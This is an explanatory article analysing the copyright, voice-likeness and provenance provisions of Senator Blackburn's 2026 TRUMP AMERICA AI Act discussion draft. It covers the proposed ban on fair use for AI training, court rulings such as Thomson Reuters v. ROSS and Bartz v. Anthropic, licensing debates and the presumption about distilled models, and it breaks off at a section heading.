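# Copyright and creator protections in Senator Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act draft

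## What the draft is and what it offers creators

The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act is a proposed United States federal law on artificial intelligence. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, released the 291-page draft on 18 March 2026. Its name is an acronym, and the full name begins *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine Intelligence*. The draft is divided into seventeen parts, called titles. Four of them protect people who make creative work or whose voice and face others can imitate. The rest cover subjects such as children's safety online, liability for AI products, political bias, jobs and data centers.

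The text is a discussion draft, meaning bill text that a member of Congress circulates for comment before introducing it. It has no legal force, though its first page has the standard wording of an introduced bill, with blanks for the bill number and committee. In *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins judged the draft the most comprehensive federal AI legislation yet proposed and warned clients to expect revisions. The voice and likeness title later became a separate bill, which was stuck in the Senate in December 2026.

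### The executive order behind it

Blackburn presents the draft as a way to write President Trump's Executive Order 14365 into statute. Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025, and the Federal Register published it as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He complained that companies faced fifty different state regimes for AI, and he wanted one "minimally burdensome" national standard instead. An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot change the Copyright Act. Trump therefore told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told two White House advisers to draft a recommendation for Congress. Copyright appears only once in the order, in a statement that the future framework should ensure that "copyrights are respected".

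Blackburn promised "one federal rulebook" that would protect children, creators, conservatives and communities in her press release, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She had told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that Trump asked her to introduce the framework. However, when Mitchell asked the White House whether it supported the draft, a spokesperson mentioned only "productive conversations with legislators" (*Blackburn Releases Framework for AI Rulebook*, 2026). Two days after the release, the White House issued its own framework, which advised Congress to leave the dispute over AI training and copyright to the courts.

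The word "codify" does not fit the creator titles well, because Trump's order has no rules on training data, voices or labels to write into statute. The policy in these titles is Blackburn's.

The draft also only loosely matches what Trump wanted on state law. He wanted Congress to preempt conflicting state AI laws, which means displacing them with federal law. Section 1701 instead preserves "any generally applicable law", including when it addresses AI. In *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen told Duball that she expected state rules on bias audits and automated decisions to survive. If she is right, companies would have to follow federal rules as well as many state ones. Title XII has a separate preemption clause for voice and likeness claims, with exceptions that matter for Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024.

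### Three existing bills and one new text

Title XII, the NO FAKES Act, would give every person a federal right to authorize digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. A digital replica is a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that others can readily identify as that person's voice or likeness. Title XIII, the TRAIN Act, would let copyright owners subpoena a developer for copies or records of their works if they believe in good faith that the developer trained a generative model on them. Title XIV, the COPIED Act, would require commercial toolmakers to offer machine-readable labels recording where digital content came from, and would protect those labels from removal. It would also require the owner's consent before anyone commercially trains AI on labeled works. Title XV would amend the Copyright Act so that unauthorized copying of works for AI training could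 never count as fair use, the main defense to infringement claims.

Titles XII to XIV were all separate bills before Blackburn gathered them into the draft. Title XV is new text. Blackburn's section-by-section summary, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, covers it in one sentence on training and fair use, but Title XV also contains a rule for models built from other models, a rule that makes some AI output infringing, and a bar on copyright in unauthorized AI-made adaptations.

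The creator provisions changed considerably in three months. On 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump's order, Blackburn published an outline, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It proposed a federal right to sue companies that trained AI on a person's personal or copyrighted data without explicit consent. It also proposed nondiscriminatory access to licensed content for AI developers, apparently so that large companies could not monopolize it. Neither proposal is in the creator titles of the March draft. The draft replaces the right to sue with the change to fair use, adds the subpoenas and labels, and keeps the NO FAKES provisions and the rule on AI-made adaptations.

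That substitution narrowed who benefits. The December right would have covered anyone's personal data, but Title XV protects only copyright holders, who have to enforce their rights through an ordinary copyright suit and meet all its conditions.

### The copyright law underneath

American copyright protects original works such as books, songs, photographs, films, recordings and software from the moment a human author fixes them in a lasting form. The owner then has the exclusive right to copy the work, adapt it, distribute copies and, for most kinds of work, perform or display it in public, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Basics*. For sound recordings, the performance right covers only digital transmission, such as streaming. Doing any of these things without permission infringes the copyright unless an exception applies. Copyright leaves ideas, methods and discoveries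 free for everyone to use.

The right to adapt covers derivative works, which are new works based on an earlier one, such as a translation, a film of a novel, or a new arrangement of a song. A song in another band's general style is normally not a derivative work, because copyright does not protect style.

Fair use is the exception at the center of the AI dispute. Judges developed it in the nineteenth century, and Congress wrote it into section 107 of the Copyright Act in 1976. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Fair Use Index* sets out the four factors that courts weigh:

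1. The purpose and character of the use. Nonprofit and educational uses do better than commercial ones, and so do "transformative" uses, which add something new and do not substitute for the original.
2. The nature of the work. Copying a novel or a song is harder to defend than copying a technical article.
3. The amount copied, in both quantity and importance. A short extract can be too much if it is the heart of the work, though courts have sometimes accepted the copying of a whole one.
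4. The effect on the market for the original, including the harm that would follow if the use became widespread.

Courts decide fair use case by case, and no set number of words or notes is safe to copy. Title XV would replace that case-by-case judgment for unauthorized AI training with a rule that it is not fair use.

To get paid, a creator must do more than win the argument on fair use. For American works, the owner must apply to register the work and receive the Copyright Office's decision before suing. Owners can claim statutory damages and attorneys' fees only if they registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. A songwriter who never registered a song still owns the copyright, but would have to register before suing and then prove an actual loss or show the infringer's profits from the song.

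Statutory damages, which are amounts set by law, remove that burden. Under the current version of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 504* (2025), a court awards between $750 and $30,000 for each work. It can award up to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was willful, or as little as $200 if the infringer proves that it had no reason to know it was infringing. Awards are per work, not per copy, so a developer that copied one novel fifty times owes one award. All the parts of a compilation count as a single work.

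These sums are modest for one book, but AI developers copy works in bulk. For 100,000 timely registered works, statutory damages would total $75 million at the ordinary minimum and up to $15 billion if the infringement was willful. An author whose novel was one of millions of works in a training set would struggle to show how much that copy cost her, so most of the threat to developers comes from statutory damages.

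Title XV would not change these amounts, but it could change who pays them. Under section 504, a nonprofit university, library or archive owes no statutory damages for copying that it reasonably believed to be fair use. If Congress declared that unauthorized training is never fair use, a university that trained its own model without authorization could hardly have reasonably believed that its copying was fair use.

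### Why training involves copying

A generative model is a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on numbers, often billions of them, called parameters or weights. The Copyright Office's 2025 report on AI training describes machine learning as building a statistical model from examples, according to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025). To build a text model, developers download web pages and books to their own servers, remove duplicates and junk, and cut the text into short pieces that they convert into numbers. The model then predicts the next piece of a passage, and the software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can produce fluent text. Image and music generators learn by related methods. Developers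 make copies before the model produces any text, because downloading a book makes a copy, and cleaning and storing it usually makes more.

The Copyright Office took the position in the same report that deleting the files afterwards does not solve the problem, according to Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It is harder to say whether the finished weights are themselves a copy. A model does not store books as files, yet some models can reproduce passages from their training data almost word for word. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, updated on 17 November 2026, still lists whether training infringes copyright among the issues the technology raises.

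Title XV defines training broadly, including ingestion, analysis and embedding, which means converting works into lists of numbers. It also uses the terms fine-tuning, inference and distillation. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower material, and inference is running a finished model to get an output. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another and may never handle the original works.

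### Voices, platforms and section 230

Copyright protects a recording of a song but not the singer's voice. If someone uses software to make a new track in that voice, with no sounds from an existing recording, the singer's copyright in old recordings gives no claim against it. The singer must rely on the right of publicity, a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's name, likeness or voice. States differ on which uses it covers and how long it lasts after death. Title XII would add a federal right, separate from copyright, covering digital replicas.

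Replicas spread mostly through online platforms, where two existing rules determine who is liable for them. The first, notice and takedown, comes from section 512 of the Copyright Act. A service that hosts users' uploads avoids paying damages for their infringements if it meets certain conditions, including promptly removing material after the copyright owner sends a proper notice. Lawyers call this protection a safe harbor, and Title XII includes a separate one for replicas.

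The second rule is section 230 of the Communications Act, which shields online services from most civil liability for what their users post but makes an exception for intellectual property law. Under Title XII, that exception would cover the new replica right, so a platform could not use section 230 to defeat a claim. Title III would later repeal section 230 outright.

### When the provisions would start

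The Act would take effect 180 days after enactment unless another provision sets a different date (section 1703). The creator provisions and the repeal of section 230 would take effect as follows.

| Provision | Start |
|---|---|
| Subpoenas for training records (Title XIII) | On enactment |
| Voice and likeness right (Title XII) | 180 days after enactment |
| Ban on removing provenance labels, and consent rule for labeled works (Title XIV) | 180 days after enactment |
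| No fair use for AI training (Title XV) | 180 days after enactment |
| Toolmakers' duty to offer provenance labels (Title XIV) | 2 years after enactment |
| Repeal of section 230 (Title III) | 2 years after enactment |

Copyright owners could begin asking for training records about six months before the fair use rule changed. The subpoena provision has no cutoff date for training, so it would cover models already on the market.

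Title XIV would require developers to get consent before training on labeled works, but this rule would take effect about eighteen months before toolmakers had to offer creators a way to label their work. Until then, the rule would mainly help people whose software already attaches labels.

Title XII would impose liability only for conduct after the date of enactment and, where a license or contract covers the conduct, only if the parties signed it after that date. The title would take effect 180 days after enactment. Its wording could be read to make a replica published in between actionable once the title is in force, but does not settle the question. The right also extends to people who died before enactment and passes to their heirs.

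Title XV has no comparable clause, so a court would have to decide whether a developer that finished training a model before the rule took effect could still plead fair use for that training.

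## The rule that AI training is not fair use

Section 1501 of the draft would add a subsection (b) to section 107 of the Copyright Act, the fair use provision. Under the new section 107(b)(2), copying or processing copyrighted works without authorization to build AI "shall not constitute fair use". The four fair use factors would still apply to other uses. Courts currently decide AI training cases on detailed evidence about what a model does and whom it harms, and judges have disagreed about whether training is fair use.

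### The wording

The rule applies only to "unauthorized" use, but the published draft does not specify who must authorize it. Section 1502, on AI-made adaptations, refers to authorization "of the copyright owner", and a court would probably read section 1501 the same way. The owner is often not the creator. For example, a record label could license its whole catalog for training without asking the musicians, unless their contracts gave them a say.

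A court might also infer permission from an owner's conduct. In 2006 a federal court in Nevada held that a website owner who knew how to block Google's stored copies of web pages, but chose not to, had given Google an implied license. AI developers could make the same argument about sites that leave their pages open to automated collection, and nothing in section 1501 rules it out.

The rule covers "reproduction, copying, or computational processing". Reproduction and copying mean much the same thing, but processing is broader, since software processes a text whenever it counts the words or checks the spelling. The definition of training is also broad. It covers ingestion, analysis and embedding, as well as "computational processing" that serves to develop or improve a model's "parameters, weights, or capabilities", and the word "includes" means the list is not exhaustive. Parameters and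 weights have a settled technical meaning, but "capabilities" could refer to anything a program becomes able to do.

The copying must also be "for the purpose of" training, fine-tuning, developing or creating AI. A company that scanned books to build a search index and trained a model on the scans years later could argue that the original scanning falls outside the rule, though any new copies it made for the training would be covered. "Developing" arguably includes some copying that "training" does not clearly cover, such as copying news articles into a test set to measure a finished model.

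The draft takes its definition of AI from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. Congress wrote it for a law that coordinates federal research, where a broad definition does little harm. In section 1501, it would cover much software unrelated to writing, music or art. Title XIII, by contrast, limits its subpoenas to generative models.

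The heading of subsection (b) includes the terms "inference" (running a finished model) and "commercial use", and paragraph (2) is headed "Training and inference exclusion", but the rule itself contains neither term. Some law firms' summaries follow the headings and list inference among the things the rule covers. American courts, however, use headings to interpret unclear wording, not to add to clear wording. A person who pastes a newspaper article into a chatbot for a summary could therefore probably still claim fair use for that copy, and so could the company that runs the chatbot.

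The rule would apply to a university or a hobbyist as much as to OpenAI. Its heading refers to "commercial use", which suggests a rule for businesses, but the sentence below the heading has no commercial limit.

### What courts have decided so far

The main rulings come from three cases. One concerns a legal search engine and the other two concern large language models trained on books.

ROSS Intelligence built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each pairing a question with four to six passages graded by relevance. The contractor took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors attach to opinions on Westlaw, the company's research service. Anyone may use the opinions freely, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes and sued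 ROSS. Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected ROSS's fair use defense in February 2025, as Klehr's *In a first of its kind ruling* (2025) reported.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, affirmed the decision, becoming the first American appeals court to rule on AI training. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose, so its use was not fair.

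Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, went through the court's reasoning factor by factor. ROSS pointed out that its users never saw a headnote. The court accepted that this was arguably a slight difference, but focused on the two products' ultimate purpose. Both helped researchers find relevant law, which made ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best". Earlier cases had allowed programmers to copy code when they needed it to make programs work together. ROSS had no such need, because it could have written its questions from ten million free opinions.

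ROSS had used less than a tenth of one percent of Westlaw's headnotes, and Bibas had decided the third factor, the amount copied, in ROSS's favor. The appeals court disagreed, treating each headnote as a complete work and finding that ROSS took more than it needed. The fourth factor, market harm, also went against ROSS, which had advertised against Westlaw and won over some of Westlaw's law firm customers. Only the second factor, the nature of the work, slightly favored ROSS.

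According to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, the court also found that a market for headnotes as AI training text "is rapidly developing", and that this market counted even though Thomson Reuters had not licensed the headnotes to others. Mills overstates the decision by presenting it as a general rule that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court weighed the market together with ROSS's direct competition, and ROSS's system generated no text of its own.

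Both sides are already arguing over how far the decision extends. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, took it as a warning to chatbot makers. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* noted that the judges stressed this was not a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expected others to test its reasoning almost immediately.

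Two federal trial judges in northern California had ruled for developers of language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued Anthropic over books used to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explained that he ruled separately on Anthropic's collection of pirated books. Anthropic had downloaded millions of them and kept them in a permanent central library, which he held was not fair use.

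The authors and Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files, according to Mills. The payment is about $3,100 per work, roughly four times the ordinary minimum for statutory damages. It is a poor guide to the price of training, because Alsup had already held the training lawful and the authors' remaining claim was about piracy.

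Section 1501 would matter most to developers that bought or otherwise lawfully obtained their copies, because they have the best fair use arguments today. It would have added little in *Bartz*, where the plaintiffs could already claim statutory damages for each work in the pirated library.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but with evident reluctance. He thought training on copyrighted books would often be unlawful because a model can flood the market with competing works, a theory known as market dilution. The thirteen authors who sued Meta lost because they had offered no meaningful evidence of such harm. Chhabria's discussion of dilution did not decide the case and does not bind other courts.

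The judges disagreed on several points that section 1501 would make irrelevant. Alsup found that a model's ability to produce competing books is not a harm that copyright law recognizes, and compared the authors' complaint to an objection to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria thought the comparison was badly wrong because one company's model can produce far more text than schoolchildren could. Alsup also judged the pirated library separately from the training, while Chhabria judged Meta's downloads in light of the training they were for.

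Both California judges refused to count the fees that authors might have earned from licensing their books for training. They considered it circular to count those fees, since a developer owes them only if the training is unlawful. The Third Circuit did count a developing market for training licenses, but its ruling does not bind courts in California or New York, where the largest cases are pending.

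The table shows how the copying in these cases would fare if section 1501 had applied at the time.

| Copying | What the court held | Under section 1501 |
|---|---|---|
| ROSS used headnotes to train a legal search engine | Not fair use | Not fair use, even if ROSS had not competed with Westlaw |
| Anthropic trained models on books | Fair use | Not fair use |
| Anthropic scanned books it had bought, to keep in its library | Fair use | Depends on whether the purpose was to develop AI |
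| Anthropic kept a library of pirated books | Not fair use | Not fair use |
| Meta trained models on books | Fair use on the evidence given | Not fair use |

The U.S. Copyright Office's May 2025 report found that some training uses may qualify as fair and others may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. The Office thought noncommercial research was likely to be fair if the model could not reproduce the works it had learned from. It thought a fair-use defense was unlikely to succeed if a developer used pirated works to produce competing content when licenses were reasonably available. It also supported the dilution theory. Section 1501 would rule out fair use for both the research and the use of pirated works.

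### Cases still to be decided

By early November 2026, American courts had not settled whether AI training is fair use (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). The largest open case combines about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including suits by the Authors Guild and the New York Times, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September the two sides asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Most of the briefs filed by early November supported the copyright owners, according to Harfield (2026) of the Copyright Alliance, which is on their side. In *AI and Copyrights* (2026), the technology trade group CCIA, which is on the other side, called the litigation the most important opportunity yet to resolve the issue.

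Music cases will test the fair use defense against particularly well-organized copyright owners. Record labels sued Suno, a company whose software generates songs, in June 2024 over about 560 recordings, and later brought a second suit over more than 60,000. On 30 October 2026, Suno asked to pause the second suit until the court ruled on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). If every recording in the second suit counted as a separate, timely registered work, statutory damages would range from $45 million at the ordinary minimum to $9 billion for willful infringement. By late November, Suno faced nine music cases in three federal courts, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*.

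Music publishers are also suing Anthropic in California over song lyrics. In March 2026 they asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both in training Claude and in Claude's output (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic replied in April that the training was fair use and that users cause any lyrics to appear in Claude's output (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026).

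At a hearing on 21 October, Lee seemed open to the view that training on lyrics is fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. But at another hearing nine days later, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output in dispute (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). On 4 November, a federal judge in California dismissed the publishers' claims over more than 20,000 other songs, though the publishers may amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

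### What an owner would still have to prove

Section 1501 would remove a defense without making training an infringement in itself. An owner would still have to prove ownership of a valid copyright and show that the developer copied protected expression. That can take a lot of work. In the ROSS case, ROSS's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that closely matched the memo questions, and the trial judge compared each one with the memo and the original opinion. He found copying beyond reasonable dispute in 2,243 of them.

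ROSS also disputed whether the headnotes could be copyrighted, an argument that section 1501 would have left open. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argued that the court misunderstood the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. A one-sentence summary of a legal rule is a plausible example. The court had reasoned that an editor had to decide which points of law mattered and how to word them. Developers that copy facts, short definitions or technical standards would keep this defense even if they could not claim fair use.

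Owners of books and songs have less trouble showing originality, but they often cannot tell whether a developer used their work. The subpoenas in Title XIII address that problem.

The phrase "computational processing" is odd because processing is not one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights. A developer that processed a work without copying it would not need a fair use defense. In practice this makes little difference, because training software loads text into a computer's memory, and American courts have generally treated text in memory as a copy unless it stays there only for a moment. A plaintiff might still argue that Congress must have meant processing to infringe, since the phrase would otherwise have no purpose. That argument would be hard to win because Section 1501 does not amend the list of exclusive rights.

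Developers would also keep other defenses, such as a license or the three-year limit for bringing a copyright claim. They could also train abroad, because American copyright law generally does not apply to copying done entirely in another country. Japan's copyright law broadly permits copying for data analysis. A developer that trained there could offer the model to American customers with less risk of liability under section 1501, though it might still face claims over what the model contains or produces, which other parts of Title XV address.

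Some claims against developers do not depend on fair use. Mills reported that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026 for allegedly getting around technical barriers on their websites. That claim concerns how the company obtained the articles, and section 1501 would not change it.

Developers could also challenge the rule under the First Amendment. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Supreme Court described fair use as one of copyright law's built-in protections for free speech. It upheld longer copyright terms without closer First Amendment scrutiny partly because Congress had not altered the "traditional contours" of copyright. A developer could argue that excluding a whole category of copying from fair use would alter those contours. No court has ruled on such an exclusion for AI, and the outcome is uncertain.

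### Search engines, spam filters and research

The draft's broad definition of AI matters most for software that does not generate anything. The law professor Matthew Sag pointed out in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026) that, before chatbots, courts had found fair use in search engines, plagiarism detection and the computational analysis of texts. These tools have to copy whole works but do not normally show the public the author's expression. Much of this software now uses machine learning and so meets the definition.

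The rule would cover some of the copying that search engines do. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Google could scan whole libraries to let people search the text of books. Copying pages to build a word index would probably stay outside section 1501, because the purpose is to help people find pages rather than to develop AI. But modern search engines also train models to rank results, and the rule would cover copying for that purpose. The operator would then need permission, which a website owner might imply by not blocking its crawler.

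The rule would also affect spam filters. The sender of an email normally owns its copyright, so a mail provider that trains its filter on incoming messages copies the work of people who never agreed to its terms. Under section 1501, the provider could not claim fair use. Lawsuits are unlikely, since hardly anyone registers an email with the Copyright Office or could prove a financial loss. Even so, the draft would, apparently unintentionally, remove the legal basis for an ordinary and useful practice.

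The risk to scholarship is more serious. A literature professor who trains a small program to sort modern novels by genre copies complete works by professional authors, many of whom have registered their copyrights. Existing section 107 lists scholarship and research among the purposes that can be fair, but subsection (b) has no exception for them. The effect on medical models would depend on their training data. A hospital can usually authorize training on records and reports that it owns, and a routine scan may have too little human creativity to qualify for copyright. Training on journal articles would require the publishers' permission or open licenses.

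Library and digital rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), the American Library Association and the Internet Archive, had already asked the Third Circuit to reverse the ruling against ROSS. ROSS lost because it competed with the company whose work it copied. Under section 1501, a free tool for public libraries that used the same headnotes would also lose. Congress could avoid most of these results by limiting the rule to generative AI, as Title XIII does, or by adding an exception for noncommercial research.

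### Training that has already happened

Section 1501 has no clause on earlier training or pending suits, so courts would apply the general rule from *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). The Supreme Court held in that case that a new statute does not normally attach new liability to past acts unless Congress clearly intended it. OpenAI, Suno and Anthropic could therefore still plead fair use for models they trained before section 1501 took effect.

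Plaintiffs would have one textual argument for applying the ban to past training. Section 1501 is titled "Clarification regarding artificial intelligence training and fair use", and courts sometimes apply a clarifying amendment to past events on the theory that the law always meant what the amendment says. The label alone would probably not persuade a court, because Alsup and Chhabria had both found training to be fair use under the old wording, and a flat ban is hard to describe as a clarification of that wording.

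The new rule would cover every new model and every update that involved fresh copying of a work. A company could keep running an old model, since running it is not training, but it would need permission to copy the same books again to train the next one. Companies replace their models often, so the rule would soon affect most of the market even without applying to past training.

### The dispute over licensing

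The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argued in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) that developers would need a license for any copyrighted material in their training data. It called this requirement incompatible with a thriving American AI industry. The think tank is broadly correct about the requirement as a matter of law, but its claim about the industry is a prediction, and it gave no estimate of what licenses would cost or how much American companies would lose.

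The Justice Department made a similar case in court on 1 September 2026, when it urged Stein to hold that training language models is fair use. It argued that requiring paid licenses would put American companies at a competitive disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). It also cited national security and called market dilution a "deeply flawed" theory (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). Stein is free to ignore the filing. Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported for Axios that it took key agencies by surprise, so it is less certain to reflect the views of the whole administration. The White House had advised Congress to leave the question to the courts.

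Sag, who has argued for more than a decade that this kind of copying is fair, doubts that licensing would work at the scale AI training requires. Collective licensing can handle millions of rights, as ASCAP does for songwriters and publishers, but training a frontier model takes trillions of tokens, the short pieces into which developers cut text. One trillion tokens is roughly the text of seven or eight million full-length novels. Much web text comes from people who wrote a single post and whom nobody could now find. Sag expects a market for access to concentrated, valuable collections such as Reddit, but none for everything else.

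Creators' groups reply that developers already license training data. In its brief to Stein, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argued that robust markets for training licenses exist and that courts should count the harm to them. It also argued that training is not transformative, that OpenAI is wrong to rely on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, and that knowingly using pirated works should weigh heavily against a developer. The clearest example of a working deal is in music, where Suno settled with Warner Music and now trains on licensed recordings (Boisvert, 2026).

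These two accounts of licensing are compatible because they fit different kinds of work. A few large companies control much of recorded music, so a developer can license a useful collection in a handful of negotiations. The same is true of some publishers, news archives and large websites. Sag's objection is much stronger for scattered text on the open web. Section 1501 treats both kinds of work the same. It would create no collective license and has no exception for works whose owners a developer cannot find.

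In practice, the rule's cost to developers would depend on who could afford to sue. Most people who post online never register the copyright in their writing, so they would rarely find a lawsuit worthwhile. Developers might license the registered catalogs of publishers and labels, then use everything else without a license and risk being sued. That would be cheaper than licensing everything, but they would be breaking the law for most of their data. Large developers could bear that risk more easily than small ones.

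Creators also make an argument based on consent, which does not depend on whether licensing is efficient. A novelist may not want her books in a model at any price, and under current law a developer that wins on fair use can ignore her refusal. Section 1501 would give her a legal right to refuse, unless a publisher owned her copyright, in which case the publisher would decide.

The evidence on lost income is weaker. The writers who sued in *Kadrey* lost for lack of proof, even though the judge was receptive to the idea that AI output would cut into their sales. License fees are easier to measure, but they go first to the copyright owner. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Warner and Universal over money from their AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). Section 1501 would strengthen the bargaining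 position of labels and publishers with AI companies, but it has no provision on how they share the proceeds with the people who wrote or performed the work.

### The European opt-out

The European Union starts from the opposite default. Under its 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has reserved that right. For work published online, the owner must reserve it in a machine-readable form. Research organizations and cultural heritage institutions have a separate exception for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out of it.

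The default determines what happens when an owner does nothing. In Europe a developer may generally train on a forgotten blog post, while under section 1501 it would need permission that nobody is likely to give. The European rule is easier on developers and researchers, but creators have to know about the opt-out, apply it to every copy they control and hope that crawlers follow it.

The EU also tries to stop companies from avoiding its rules by training elsewhere. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. Under Recital 106, in the Act's explanatory preamble, this requirement should apply wherever the training took place. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts that recital with the Justice Department's filing, because a company that wins on fair use in New York could still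 face the European requirement when it sells its model in the EU. Section 1501 has no equivalent for models trained abroad.

European disputes still go to court despite an opt-out system. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and songwriters, won a copyright case against Suno in 2026 (Green, 2026, *Humans 1, AI 0*).

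## Liability for distilled models and for AI output

The ban on fair use covers the copying done to build a model, while two other paragraphs of section 1501 cover the finished model and its output. New section 107(b)(3) would presume that certain models contain the underlying copyrighted works, and new section 107(b)(4) would make some AI output infringing. Section 1502 would deny copyright to AI-made adaptations that the owner of the original did not authorize. These three provisions take up less than two pages of the draft and leave many basic questions open.

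### The presumption about distilled models

Section 107(b)(3) covers any AI created "in whole or in part through inference, distillation, or similar processes". Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Under ordinary rules, a company could train one model on pirated novels, distill it into a second, and argue that the second was never trained on the novels. A novelist would then have to prove that her words had passed through the first model into the second.

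The draft reverses that burden. A court would treat the student as incorporating the copyrighted works behind it unless the developer proved one of two things:

- Exception A: the developer made the student "exclusively using authorized materials".
- Exception B: no copyrighted expression from the teacher's training data is "embedded in or reproducible by" the student.

The word "incorporate" matters because of how courts define adaptation. When Congress wrote the Copyright Act of 1976, a House committee explained that a work infringes the adaptation right only if it incorporates part of the earlier work in some form. Authors have argued, with little success, that AI models are themselves derivative works of the books they were trained on. Judge Chhabria called the theory "nonsensical" in an early ruling in *Kadrey*. The draft would presume incorporation, which authors have been unable to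 prove.

The legal effect of the presumption is less clear. The paragraph is headed "Derivative model liability", but its text does not provide that a model infringes because it incorporates a work. A court would also have to decide whether the presumption establishes that the model took a substantial amount of the work. If the model counted as an infringing copy, the copyright owner could seek damages and ask the court to order the model destroyed, a remedy that copyright law already allows.

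The presumption also doesn't explicitly cover the teacher's training data. It covers works used to train "the AI", which grammatically means the student, and the term "source AI" appears only in exception B. A court would probably include the teacher's training data anyway, because exception B would otherwise make little sense.

### How common distillation is

Developers routinely distill models, mostly to make smaller and cheaper ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used its 671-billion-parameter R1 model to train models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters, according to *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026). The paper also lists Google's Gemma models as distilled. Developers distill their competitors' models too, as *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) noted.

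The word "inference", which means running a model, widens the presumption further. Developers run existing models to write practice problems, rewrite web pages and grade a new model's answers. A model trained with any of this help was arguably created "in part through inference". On that reading, the presumption would cover most new language models. On a narrower reading, it would apply to a company that distilled its model but not to one that trained directly on pirated novels.

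The most prominent distillation dispute involves China. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests. It alleges, for example, that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies called distillation itself legitimate and useful, but objected to the scale of the campaigns and to the companies' use of proxy services to get around regional restrictions and terms of use.

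The presumption would apply to these Chinese models, but it would not help Anthropic or OpenAI much, because it benefits the owners of the works in the teacher's training data, and text that Claude writes on its own has no copyright. Those owners might struggle to enforce an American judgment in China. American companies that host or adapt Chinese models would be easier to sue. These companies could find it hard to defend themselves, because the draft requires "the developer" to rebut the presumption, and the developer's records would be in China.

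The draft also does not limit how far back the presumption goes in a chain of distilled models. A startup that distilled Kimi K3 would be using a model that was itself distilled from Claude, and might be held liable for the copying of books that only Anthropic had copied.

### Proving what a model does not contain

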